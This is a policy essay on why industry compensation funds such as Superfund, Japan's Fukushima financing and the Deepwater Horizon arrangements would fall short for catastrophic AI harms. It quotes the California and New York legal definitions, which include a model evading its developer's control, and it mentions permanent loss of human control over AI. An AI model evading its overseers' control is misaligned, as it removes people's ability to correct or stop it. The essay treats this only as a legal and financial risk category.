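# Why compensation and cleanup funds fall short for catastrophic AI risk

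## How hazard funds work and what they take for granted

A hazard fund is a pool of money raised from an industry to clean up or compensate for the harm it causes. Governments have set up such funds for problems such as contaminated land, oil spills and coal miners' lung disease. The money usually comes from a levy that companies in the industry must pay whether or not they have hurt anyone. These funds are appealing because victims can get help without first winning a long lawsuit, and the industry pays for its own accidents instead of leaving taxpayers to do so.

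Several writers have proposed similar funds for advanced AI, financed by a charge on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The harms they consider range from a costly cyberattack to human extinction. Hazard funds were developed for much more ordinary harms, such as leaking drums and oil on beaches, and their design relies on features of those harms that people rarely state. Whether a fund could work for AI depends on how many of those features AI harms share.

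### The working cycle

To finance a hazard fund, legislators pick a quantity that roughly tracks the hazard and that a tax collector can measure with little dispute, such as barrels of crude oil or tons of coal, and charge a fixed sum per unit. The receipts build up into a reserve. This money is collected ex ante, before the harm happens. A fund can also collect ex post, by billing the industry after an accident, once the damage has been assessed.

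When harm occurs, a claimant such as a sick miner, a fishing business, or a state agency with a contaminated field applies to the fund. The administrators then need evidence that the industry's activity, and ideally one company's activity, caused the harm. If they are satisfied, they pay the claimant or hire contractors to do the cleanup. Finally, they try to recover what they spent from whoever was responsible.

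Recovering money from the company responsible comes last, but it matters because a per-barrel levy charges careful and careless refineries the same rate. A company that cuts corners pays more only if it is later billed for the damage. If nobody can identify the culprit, or the culprit has no money, the careful companies end up paying for the careless ones. The fund may still help victims, but it does very little to prevent the next accident.

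### Superfund

The American Superfund, which cleans up contaminated land, has all of these parts. Congress created it in 1980, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it. Its levies applied to crude oil, 42 basic chemicals used to make many others, and later corporate income. In 1995 refineries paid 9.7 cents a barrel and chemical makers between $0.22 and $4.87 a ton, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). Congress reasoned that petrochemicals and other commercial chemicals were common sources of contamination, and it taxed refineries without requiring proof that any particular one had spilled anything.

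Whoever left the waste still has to pay for its cleanup. EPA's *Superfund Liability* describes this liability as strict, meaning that a company must pay for harm it caused even if it was not careless. The liability also covers acts before 1980, and when nobody can separate the damage done by several polluters, any one of them may owe for the entire cleanup. EPA explains that the government does not have to prove that a given company's waste escaped, only that waste of the same type was found at the site. Among the options in EPA's *Superfund Enforcement*, the agency can force the polluter to do the work, or do it with fund money and recover the cost afterwards. The Congressional Research Service says the fund exists to pay for cleanup at sites where the responsible parties have vanished or gone broke.

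The fund's income has been much less reliable than the liability. Congress let the levies lapse at the end of 1995, and by the end of fiscal 2003 the fund had spent everything they had brought in. General tax revenue then covered most of the cost for nearly two decades. Congress brought back the chemical levy in July 2022, at double the old rates, and the oil levy in January 2023. Forecasters had expected about $2.5 billion from the two in fiscal 2024, but the next year's budget put the figure at about $1.2 billion. For fiscal 2025, EPA expected about $2.17 billion, but the quarterly receipts in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, a federal spending record, add up to about $1.61 billion. E&E News' *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax* reports that, three years after the oil levy returned, two Republican members of Congress sponsored a bill to repeal it, arguing that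 cheaper energy means cheaper goods.

Superfund is a working fund with a lenient standard of proof, known polluters and contamination that stays in place, but it still needed a bailout from general tax revenue.

### Five assumptions

The cycle runs smoothly only if five things are true.

1. *The harm can be repaired or priced.* Contractors can dig out bad soil, and a court can put a figure on a lost fishing season. Even Superfund stays on the easy side of this line: polluters are liable for damage to natural resources, but Congress barred the fund from paying for it. Some AI harms have no obvious invoice at all. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point to election interference and damage to the information environment, neither of which translates neatly into injuries or broken property. Beyond these lies irremediable harm, which no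 payment or cleanup can undo or make good.

2. *Someone can trace the cause.* Superfund's light standard works because chemicals sit in the ground and a laboratory can say what they are. With AI, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, a person whose bank login a criminal steals may never learn that an AI system helped, let alone which one. Even a victim who did know would face a string of possible defendants, from the original developer to whoever later modified the model.

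3. *Past losses show what to charge.* This fails when losses are fat-tailed, which means that rare, enormous events make up much of the expected total. Suppose an activity does $100 million of damage in a normal year and, with a chance of one in a thousand each year, $1 trillion. The true average is about $1.1 billion a year. Yet about 95 times in 100, fifty years of records would contain no disaster, and a levy based on those records would raise less than a tenth of the right amount. AI is in a worse position than this invented case, since nobody knows the one-in-a-thousand figure either.

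4. *The largest loss is within reach of the fund or its backstop.* A backstop is a promise, usually by government, to pay losses above what companies and insurers can bear. American nuclear law shows how a legislature can tidy the books without meeting this condition. It imposes a liability cap, a legal limit on what the responsible company must pay, set at the insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, remark that the cap speeds payment to victims but does nothing to limit the harm itself. The Fukushima accident of 2011 put a similar gap to the test in Japan.

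5. *The payers and the institutions survive the event.* Someone has to go on earning the income that the levy taxes, and courts, tax offices and banks have to stay open. Superfund went without its levies for a quarter of a century merely because Congress did not renew them. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when the 9-cent-a-barrel levy for a separate oil spill fund expired at the end of 2025, as the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) announced. Those were quiet failures in peacetime. An AI disaster could bankrupt the few developers whose payments were meant to cover it, all in the same week.

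A fund can still work when one or two of these assumptions hold only partly. Superfund relaxes the need to trace the cause, and general revenue has repeatedly made up for its weak income. But Superfund has never had to deal with several of these assumptions failing at once, with damage that money can't repair.

### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award, so the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Economists associate the problem with Steven Shavell, who analysed it in the 1980s. A company pays either the loss it causes or the value of its assets, whichever is smaller. If the company is worth $100 billion and the loss is $1 trillion, it pays at most a tenth of the loss. In practice it would pay less, because much of its market value rests on future profits that investors would no longer expect after the disaster.

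The bigger worry is how this affects the company's incentive to prevent a disaster. A safety measure that lowers the yearly chance of the trillion-dollar disaster by one percentage point is worth $10 billion a year to society (1% of $1 trillion), but at most $1 billion a year to the company in damages avoided (1% of its $100 billion worst-case bill). If the measure costs $3 billion a year, everyone else would want the company to buy it, but a company counting only its legal exposure would decline. The incentive also doesn't grow with the stakes, because the company's worst-case bill would still be $100 billion if the possible loss were $10 trillion.

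Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that the threat of a lawsuit cannot give a frontier developer financial reasons to avoid harms larger than its own capitalization. They add that judges sometimes reduce awards they consider enormous or indeterminate, which further lowers the share of the harm the company pays for. Strict liability does not help, because it determines whether a company owes money without changing how much it has. Compulsory insurance helps somewhat by adding an insurer's assets to the company's, but insurers generally want to cap their exposure too.

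Managers may fear a catastrophe for reasons other than damages, and the argument concerns only what compensation law adds to those reasons. It also assumes that companies judge the odds correctly, which there is reason to doubt. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe something like a winner's curse, in which the developers most eager to press ahead are the ones most confident that their models are safe, even if that belief is irrational.

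In principle, an ex ante levy avoids much of this problem because it collects while the company is still solvent. A developer whose work carried a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss would owe $10 billion a year, with no need to wait for a court. But the charge has to follow the risk, and charges on easily measured activity mostly don't. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) gives the example of the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government indemnity. Regulators multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully. Superfund's charge per barrel has the same weakness.

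### What AI law means by "catastrophic"

Two American states have defined catastrophic AI risk in law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. New York's act originally used the term "critical harm", defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that replaced this definition with California's wording, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

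Under both laws a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The statutory text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

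- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legal threshold is low for a discussion of catastrophe. A billion dollars is less than eight months of Superfund's levies at the fiscal 2025 rate, and 51 deaths, at an assumed $10 million each, come to $510 million. An ordinary hazard fund of reasonable size could pay for either. But neither law sets a ceiling, so the same term covers a cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of property and an engineered pandemic that kills a large share of humanity. A proposal to "cover catastrophic AI risk" can therefore be sensible for the smallest harms that meet the legal definition and hopeless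 for the largest.

Because the definition requires a single incident, it does not cover harm that builds up slowly across thousands of small events, however large the total. It also excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form elsewhere, and New York does not count lost share value as property damage.

Neither California nor New York raises a fund. Both definitions determine what developers must assess and report. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation in California, and in New York at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York does charge large frontier developers, but only for a pro rata share of the regulator's running costs. The New York Act gives victims no new right to sue, though it preserves their existing remedies, and developers can still argue that someone else was responsible. Congress could still override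 some of these state provisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported in late November 2026 that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had so far been made without a statute, while lawmakers were rewriting the leading bill to let more protective state laws stand.

### Three loss bands

Since the legal category has no upper limit, it helps to divide losses into three bands by who could pay: losses a fund can pay for, losses only a state can pay for, and losses nobody can repair.

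A fund can pay for losses ranging from those below the legal threshold up to the combined limit of its reserve, the industry's assets and the industry's insurance. A larger levy raises that limit, as does a rule that lets the fund bill every developer after an accident. Within this range, administrators still have to trace the cause of a loss and set the right charge, but they have faced both problems before.

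Only a state could pay for the trillion-dollar loss in the earlier example. At the 2025 rate, Superfund's levies would take more than 600 years to raise that sum. A large government could tax its entire economy or borrow against decades of future revenue, and it would probably come under heavy pressure to do so. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly commit to refusing relief after a major disaster, so they carry this exposure whether or not it is written into law. If he is right, the public already backstops AI for free. A hazard fund could make developers pay something for that backstop, but the fund would then be a contribution to a public guarantee, and it would be misleading to call it compensation by the industry.

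Whether money can compensate for a loss depends partly on the loss's size and partly on its kind. Courts award money for a death, even though it can't bring the person back, because there are survivors to support and a working society in which to spend it. This reasoning weakens as the number of deaths grows, and it fails completely for extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, where there may be no claimant, court or payer. Trout notes in a footnote that governments too are judgment-proof against existential risks, meaning they couldn't pay the damages. A fund can address such harm only beforehand, by changing how developers behave or by paying for prevention.

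## Fukushima: losses far above the money set aside

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant belongs in the middle band, where only a state can pay. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out cooling, and several reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had ¥120 billion of cover for harm to other people, about $770 million at the exchange rate of early 2026. The government's estimate of the total cost has since reached ¥23.4 trillion, or about $150 billion. But TEPCO has paid most claimants and still sells electricity. Whether an AI company could do the same after a disaster depends on where the other 99.5% of the money came from.

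### The law of 1961

Japan passed its Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage in 1961, two years before its first power reactor started up. *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2012) collects the statutes, with commentaries by Japanese officials and academics. The Act makes the operator strictly liable for nuclear damage and nobody else liable, so a victim cannot sue the company that built the reactor and does not have to search for a defendant. Many countries cap the operator's liability, but Japan chose not to.

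A company with an unlimited duty to pay can still pay only what it has. The Act therefore requires operators to have financial security before they run a reactor, set at ¥120 billion per site for nuclear power plants. World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws* gives the earlier figure as ¥60 billion, in force until January 2010, so the cover would have been half as large if the tsunami had struck fifteen months earlier. Operators usually meet the requirement with a private insurance contract for ordinary accidents and a government contract for what private insurers refuse to cover, including earthquakes and tsunamis.

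The government charged each site ¥36 million a year for its indemnity, or 0.03% of the ¥120 billion covered. At that rate, a site would have needed more than 3,300 years to pay in as much as it could draw out. In April 2012, after the accident, the government raised the fee to ¥240 million, which reduces that period to 500 years. Like the American indemnity fees, which were set by reactor size, the fee did not depend on how carefully the operator ran the plant. It was also based only on the ¥120 billion, so nobody was paying for the risk of a larger loss.

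The Act exempts the operator from all liability if the cause was "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" or an insurrection. The government decided that the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011 did not qualify. Parliament was told in 1961 that the clause meant something well beyond an ordinary act of God, and earlier events had been more extreme. Chile had a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in 1960, and in 1896 a tsunami on Japan's north-east coast ran up to 38.2 metres, slightly higher than the 2011 wave. Only a court could settle the question for good, but TEPCO in effect dropped it by asking for state aid on the premise that the exemption did not apply.

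Under the Act, the government must give the operator the aid it needs for damage above the security, but only if the government considers this necessary and parliament approves. The Act specifies no amount or source of money, and the legal commentary in the OECD volume describes the provision as discretionary. When the reactors melted down, Japan therefore had ¥120 billion in security and a general promise of government aid for damage above that amount.

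### A fund that opened after the disaster

The government chose not to let TEPCO go bankrupt, for reasons that Yasufumi Takahashi, a Cabinet Secretariat official, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency volume. TEPCO's bondholders ranked ahead of the victims, who would have had to wait until the bankruptcy proceedings ended. The court could not have paid for harm that appeared later. A reorganization would have kept the company operating, but it needed investors willing to take on a bill that nobody could estimate. Japan also needed TEPCO to keep staffing the wrecked plant and supplying electricity to Tokyo.

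Critics replied that TEPCO was effectively insolvent, and that a rescue would protect shareholders and banks from a risk they had chosen to take. The critics had a point. Shareholders have received no dividend since the accident, but under the rescue plans the banks were asked to keep lending, not to write off TEPCO's debt.

TEPCO asked for help on 10 May 2011. Parliament passed a new law on 3 August, and a public corporation opened on 12 September, six months after the accident. The government and the nuclear industry each provided half of its ¥14 billion in capital. The corporation, now known as NDF, later took on decommissioning, the dismantling of the ruined reactors.

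NDF's designers had in mind a mutual fund in which all nuclear operators would save up for a future accident. But the accident had already happened and the reserve was empty. The money therefore takes a roundabout route:

1. The government gives NDF special bonds, which NDF can cash whenever it needs to. The government budgeted ¥5 trillion of these in fiscal 2011, and the limit is now ¥15.4 trillion.
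2. NDF grants the cash to TEPCO, which may spend it only on compensation and has no direct duty to repay it.
3. Every nuclear operator, including TEPCO, pays NDF a yearly general contribution, based on measures such as the capacity of its reactors.
4. TEPCO alone pays a special contribution on top, out of its profits.
5. NDF passes these contributions to the Treasury until it has returned what the bonds paid out.

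The state also took over TEPCO in July 2012, when NDF became its controlling shareholder by buying ¥1 trillion of its preferred shares. This was supposed to be temporary, but under NDF and TEPCO's fifth joint business plan, *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), NDF keeps more than half of the votes.

Private insurers refused to renew their contract for Fukushima Daiichi from January 2012 because they considered the accident ongoing. The law still required TEPCO to provide security, so it had to lock up ¥120 billion in a deposit while victims were waiting for compensation.

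By September 2025 TEPCO had received ¥11.41 trillion from NDF and ¥188.9 billion under its indemnity agreements with the government, according to TEPCO's *原子力損害賠償・廃炉等支援機構からの資金の交付について* (2025). The second figure exceeds ¥120 billion presumably because the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, where the government also ordered an evacuation, had its own agreement. Japan IR's *Regarding Funds Disbursement from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) puts NDF's grants at ¥11.47 trillion in January 2026, after 165 payments. The January plan gives TEPCO's total spending on compensation, decontamination and waste storage as about ¥11.6 trillion, so practically all of that money came from the state first.

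### The growing bill

*The economic impacts of the Fukushima disaster*, a summary by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, puts the 2011 and 2012 estimates at between ¥5 trillion and ¥5.8 trillion. The later official estimates are more complete. Enerdata's *Fukushima disaster related-costs soar to US$188bn (Japan)* reports the 2013 and 2016 estimates, and The Japan Times (2023) reports a ¥1.9 trillion increase in December 2023, made up of ¥1.3 trillion for victims and ¥0.6 trillion for storing contaminated soil and other waste. The last column adds that increase to the 2016 figures.

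| ¥ trillion | 2013 | December 2016 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 5.4 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Decontamination | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Interim waste storage | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Decommissioning | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Total | 11.0 | 21.5 | 23.4 |
| Total as a multiple of the ¥120 billion security | 92 | 179 | 195 |

The comparison is a little unfair because it includes the cost of dismantling the operator's own reactors, which the security was never meant to cover. Without decommissioning, the cost is ¥15.4 trillion, still 128 times the security.

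Whenever TEPCO applied for a new round of aid, it had to state how much compensation it expected to owe. NDF and TEPCO list 24 such estimates between October 2011 and January 2026, each higher than the last, rising from ¥1.01 trillion to ¥13.67 trillion. They rose partly because TEPCO counts only what it can estimate with reasonable confidence. But a government committee that used rough statistics was also far too low when it estimated ¥4.5 trillion in October 2011, even though the damage was already visible.

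The ¥8 trillion figure for decommissioning has not changed since 2016, but it will probably rise. In July 2025 TEPCO booked a special loss of ¥903 billion for work on removing melted fuel, according to The Nation's *TEPCO books 903-B.-yen special loss over N-plant decommissioning* (2025). The January plan puts decommissioning costs already spent or foreseen at about ¥5.4 trillion. Preparations for large-scale fuel removal will take another 12 to 15 years, and TEPCO has yet to estimate much of the cost of the removal itself.

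### Who pays in the end

Each part of the bill has its own payer, at least on paper.

Nuclear operators are supposed to repay the compensation through their contributions to NDF. A mechanical projection in the January plan shows these contributions reaching the ¥9.2 trillion for victims by about 2040. But Japan's Board of Audit calculated in 2022 that recovering the money lent for compensation could take until fiscal 2064, 13 years longer than the board had estimated four years earlier, according to RNA News (2022).

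The government is counting on a ¥4 trillion profit from selling NDF's TEPCO shares to pay for decontamination. TEPCO would have to be worth about ¥7.5 trillion to yield that profit, but its market value in early February 2026 was about ¥0.93 trillion. NDF and TEPCO concede that they see no way to reach the target.

Energy taxes pay for waste storage. TEPCO is responsible for decommissioning, but part of the money comes from its subsidiary that runs the power lines around Tokyo. Customers have to use those lines whichever company sells them electricity. Customers can ordinarily expect lower charges when a grid company cuts its costs. EGC's *廃炉等負担金の確認について（回答）* (2025), a review by the electricity market regulator, explains that since 2017 the subsidiary has been able to treat its decommissioning payments as a cost and put the savings towards Fukushima instead. The regulator applies a special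 test so that customers don't unfairly miss out on price cuts, and in November 2025 it saw no need to order a cut.

Even so, TEPCO is struggling to keep up. It was meant to provide about ¥500 billion a year for compensation and decommissioning, but it averaged ¥427 billion from fiscal 2017 to 2024. It has spent more cash than it earned in every year since fiscal 2018.

Takahashi acknowledged that electricity bills cover the compensation, and that the government may add tax money if the contributions would otherwise be high enough to disrupt the power supply or people's lives. The company that caused the accident pays as much as it can afford, and the public pays the rest through electricity bills or taxes.

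The general contributions are the most contested part because they come from utilities that had no say in how TEPCO protected its plant. Takahashi defends them as similar to an insurance premium, arguing that each operator is preparing for a possible accident of its own and may reasonably include the cost in its electricity prices. TEPCO may not do this with its special contribution. The comparison with insurance is weakened because the money isn't saved for future accidents. According to the January plan, NDF gives whatever remains after its running costs to the Treasury to pay for the Fukushima accident, so an operator that has contributed for fifteen years has bought very little protection for its own customers.

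Since 2020 grid companies have also been collecting a charge from everyone who uses the network, which is meant to raise about ¥2.4 trillion over forty years. The government reasoned that past customers had paid prices for nuclear power that left out the cost of accidents. That may well be true, but today's customers are different people, and some of them buy from suppliers that have never owned a reactor. Matsukubo, writing for the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in *Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident Compensation*, criticizes the authorities for cutting the general contribution of eleven nuclear companies by ¥29.3 billion for fiscal 2021 while the public was paying more.

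These charges do as little for safety as Superfund's per-barrel levy, because they are calculated the same way whether a utility's sea wall is high or low.

The courts have not made up for this by holding individuals responsible. In July 2022, in a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about ¥13.3 trillion. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, finding that the executives had not had sufficient grounds to foresee such a tsunami. Even if the order had stood, the four retired businessmen could have paid only a tiny fraction of it.

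### What the money did not restore

Getting compensation took a lot of work. TEPCO first asked people who had fled their homes to fill out a 60-page claim form, which came with a 160-page guide, and to provide receipts and proof of income. It simplified the form after an outcry. By May 2012, the public centre that mediated disputes had received 2,432 applications and settled 153.

Some losses remained no matter how smoothly compensation was paid. Japan's economy ministry reports that evacuation orders still covered 309 square kilometres in May 2023, about a quarter of the area at the peak (METI, 2023). Fukushima Prefecture had 30,231 evacuees in May 2022, down from 164,865 ten years earlier. Fewer people went home than that fall suggests, because people who settle elsewhere can also drop out of the count. TEPCO (2025) acknowledges that many who hope to return still cannot.

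Some of the harm from Fukushima was irreparable. Compensation for a house lets a family buy another one, but it can't restore a town whose shops have closed and whose residents have scattered, and after enough years there may be nothing to return to. This loss is modest compared with the worst AI scenarios, since the people survived and the country around them kept working.

### The American alternative

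The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, settles in advance much of what Japan had to improvise. It has three layers:

- The operator buys private insurance, currently $500 million a site.
- If the damage is greater, every reactor operator in the country owes a retrospective premium, a charge on all members of an industry that falls due only after one of them has an accident. It is about $158 million a reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5%, and operators pay it in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this layer is worth close to $16 billion.
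- Above that the operator's liability ends, and Congress decides what further help to give.

The two funded layers together come to a little over $16 billion, or about ¥2.5 trillion at the exchange rate of early 2026. That is about a sixth of the ¥15.4 trillion that Fukushima has cost outside the plant. TEPCO's estimate of compensation passed ¥2.5 trillion in March 2012, a year after the accident. The American industry would have needed more than six years to pay its instalments in full.

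The amount raised by the second layer also depends on how many companies it can bill. Japan had 50 reactors in 2012, so the same rules would have raised about $9 billion there, less than a tenth of the off-site cost. Frontier AI has far fewer than 50 firms, which matters for proposals such as the developers' mutual that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests for the most extreme AI risks.

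Once losses are large enough, a legislature ends up deciding how much public money to spend, whether the operator's liability is unlimited or capped. But because TEPCO's liability is unlimited, the Japanese state can keep taking its profits for decades. An American operator that had used up its layers of coverage would keep its later earnings unless Congress passed a new law to claim them.

### What the rescue depended on

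The Japanese arrangement worked fairly well for victims, and an AI compensation scheme that did as well would be a good result. By late October 2012, TEPCO had paid about ¥1.33 trillion and settled about 206,000 of the 257,000 claims from individuals, excluding voluntary evacuees. Claimants did not have to prove that the company had been negligent. TEPCO also stayed in business, so it could run the cleanup and be billed. Bankruptcy would probably have been worse for almost everyone.

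But it would have to manage without several things that Japan could take for granted.

The harm from Fukushima came from one place, so officials could measure radiation, draw lines on a map and publish guidelines on which losses counted. Most people inside the lines had a claim. A law could make the frontier developer alone liable for harm from its model, as the plant's operator was for the nuclear accident. That would settle whom to sue, but victims would still have to show that an AI system was involved at all, and they could not show this by where they lived.

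The harm also stayed mostly within Japan, so the accident hardly tested how claims for damage abroad would be handled. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency volume notes that Japan had joined none of the nuclear liability treaties, so it was uncertain which country's law would govern such claims. A cyberattack or an engineered virus could do most of its damage outside the AI developer's country, and that country's taxpayers might be much less willing to back bonds to compensate foreigners.

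Only one company needed rescuing. The others kept paying their contributions, even though many of their reactors stood idle for years, because they also sold electricity from coal and gas. If a government responded to an AI disaster by halting every system of the same kind, a company that sold little else would lose the income it was supposed to pay from. A conglomerate with a large advertising business would be better able to pay.

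The Japanese state was able to borrow trillions of yen for victims while also rebuilding the coast that the tsunami had wrecked, and it could spread repayment over half a century. The trillion-dollar loss in the earlier example would be between six and seven times as large as Fukushima's. A large, rich country could probably finance that too, as long as the disaster had not badly damaged its own economy, but many smaller countries could not.

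Finally, the customers could not easily avoid paying. Households around Tokyo need electricity, and it reaches them over the same lines whichever retailer they choose. The state can add a charge for using those lines and be fairly confident of collecting it in 2050. AI developers' customers, by contrast, can switch to a foreign rival, run a free model on their own machines or stop paying. Many might do so after a catastrophe, when the fund would need their money most.

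## Deepwater Horizon: a fund that depended on a rich and willing company

TEPCO could compensate its neighbours only because the Japanese state advanced it the money. BP, a British oil company, paid for the largest oil spill in American waters mostly from its own income and asset sales. It also paid far more than the law seemed to require.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. The rig sank, and oil escaped from the well for 86 days. A federal court later concluded that 3.19 million barrels had reached the sea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* (2023).

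### The law in April 2010

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The act makes the owner or operator of a leaking vessel or facility the "responsible party". The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* describes the liability as strict, and any one of several responsible parties may owe the full amount, as under Superfund. States may impose additional liability.

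Under the Act, the operator of an offshore well owes all removal costs, which cover containing the oil and cleaning it up. Its liability for damages was capped at a total of $75 million. Damages include lost property, lost profits and earnings, extra public services and harm to nature.

The cap did not protect a company that had been grossly negligent, had committed wilful misconduct, or had directly caused the spill by violating a federal safety, construction or operating rule. A company also lost the protection if it failed to report the spill or cooperate with officials.

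A hazard fund, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, backed up the company. It got most of its money from a tax of 8 cents a barrel on oil. Officials can draw on the fund when the responsible party is unknown or refuses to pay, according to EPA's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund*. The fund also covered costs above the liability cap, but only up to $1 billion an incident, according to Ramseur's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*. No more than half of that could go to natural resource damage.

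These limits have barely changed. Six weeks after the explosion, the Congressional Research Service (2010) described bills in both houses that would have raised the damages cap to $10 billion, but Congress did not pass them. Regulators have since adjusted the cap for inflation, most recently to $167.8 million in 2023. The trust fund has grown to a projected $9.7 billion at the end of fiscal 2024, but it can spend only $1.5 billion of that on any one incident, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. The fund's tax, which has now lapsed, raised an average of $463 million a year between fiscal 2013 and 2022.

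### The deal at the White House

BP's executives said early on that the company would pay all legitimate claims and would not rely on the cap. On 16 June 2010, eight weeks after the explosion, they met President Obama and agreed to put $20 billion into an escrow account controlled by outside trustees, though no statute required it. BP was to pay in $5 billion in 2010 and then $1.25 billion a quarter, and it pledged American assets as security until the account was full. It also cancelled its dividend for three quarters. Both sides said that the $20 billion did not limit what BP might owe. In October BP formally waived the cap in court while denying that it had been grossly negligent.

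BP had good reasons to be generous. The liability cap had so many exceptions that it probably wouldn't have protected the company anyway, and in September 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent. The Clean Water Act allowed a penalty of up to $4,300 a barrel for a grossly negligent spill, or about $13.7 billion based on the court's figure for the oil spilled. Prosecutors had also opened a criminal investigation, and BP wanted to keep drilling in the Gulf. Joe Barton, a Republican congressman from Texas, called the escrow a "shakedown". His objection was fair as a matter of procedure, since a president had extracted $20 billion in a meeting, without a hearing or a judgment. But a shrimper who relied on the courts to lift the cap would have waited more than four years for the gross negligence ruling alone.

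### What claimants signed

Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who had run the federal fund for victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001, took over claims from individuals and businesses. His Gulf Coast Claims Facility opened on 23 August 2010. For the first three months it made emergency payments that did not affect anyone's right to sue. After that, claimants could choose between three kinds of payment:

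- a quick final payment of $5,000 for a person or $25,000 for a business, with almost no further paperwork for people who had already received emergency money;
- a final payment based on documented losses, past and future;
- interim payments for past losses only.

Anyone who took either kind of final payment had to sign a release, giving up the right to sue BP and the other companies involved. More than 100,000 claimants took the quick payment. It was a good deal for some, who had little provable loss. Others were short of cash and signed before anyone knew how the fisheries would recover. BP paid Feinberg's firm, at first $850,000 a month. In February 2011 the judge overseeing the litigation ordered him to stop describing himself as neutral or fully independent of BP.

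Still, the facility was fast. Auditors working for the Justice Department counted more than $6.2 billion in payments to over 220,000 people and businesses in about a year and a half. They also found mistakes, and correcting them brought another $64 million to about 7,300 claimants. If BP had kept to the cap and the trust fund had spent its entire limit on damages, all claimants together would have shared less than $1.1 billion.

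### The settlements and the final bill

In March 2012 BP settled with the lawyers representing most of the remaining private claimants, and a court-supervised programme replaced Feinberg's. BP expected the settlement to cost $7.8 billion, but it set no overall limit. Many businesses could qualify by showing that their revenue had fallen and recovered in a certain pattern, without further proof that the spill was the cause. BP later objected that it was paying companies the spill had not hurt. The courts enforced the settlement, and BP ended up paying well over its estimate.

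BP also pleaded guilty to criminal charges in November 2012 and agreed to pay $4 billion. In 2015 it reached a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government, five states and local governments, which a judge approved in 2016. The settlement included a $5.5 billion Clean Water Act penalty and up to $8.8 billion for natural resources, with payments spread over many years.

By early 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion.

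| | $ billion | Share of BP's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages in 2010 | 0.075 | 0.1% |
| Trust fund limit per incident in 2010 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Escrow | 20 | 31% |
| BP's total cost | 65 | 100% |

The comparison makes BP look somewhat more generous than it was. The total includes fines and more than $14 billion of response costs, which BP owed regardless of the cap. Tax relief also covered part of the total. In July 2016 BP put its cost so far at $61.6 billion before tax and $44 billion after tax, so taxpayers were bearing more than a quarter. Even so, the trust fund was tiny compared with the damage. At its later average of $463 million a year, the oil tax would have taken 140 years to raise $65 billion.

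### A company that didn't want to pay

Taylor Energy, a small Louisiana company, shows what can happen with a less cooperative operator. In September 2004, Hurricane Ivan set off an underwater mudslide that toppled one of the company's platforms in the Gulf and buried the wells. Oil leaked for more than 14 years before a Coast Guard contractor installed a system in 2019 to collect it.

In 2008, Taylor sold its producing oil and gas fields and, under an agreement with its regulator, put about $666 million into a trust for dealing with the ruined site. It plugged nine wells, then sued to recover the $432 million left in the trust, arguing that it could do nothing more that would be useful. It also asked the oil spill fund to reimburse about $350 million of its costs, on the grounds that the hurricane was an act of God. When Taylor settled in December 2021, it gave up its claim to the $432 million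 and paid about $43 million more.

Over 90% of that money was available because the government had already collected it from Taylor. By 2021 the company had been out of the oil business for 13 years, and a regulator relying on its goodwill or its income would have collected very little.

### Good improvisation or good luck?

Defenders of the BP deal can point out that claimants had money within months, the company paid for the cleanup, and the trust fund was still available for the next spill. Officials could also tailor the arrangement to the actual disaster. Congress would never have required a $20 billion escrow when it wrote the rules in 1990, and the industry would have fought hard against any attempt to do so.

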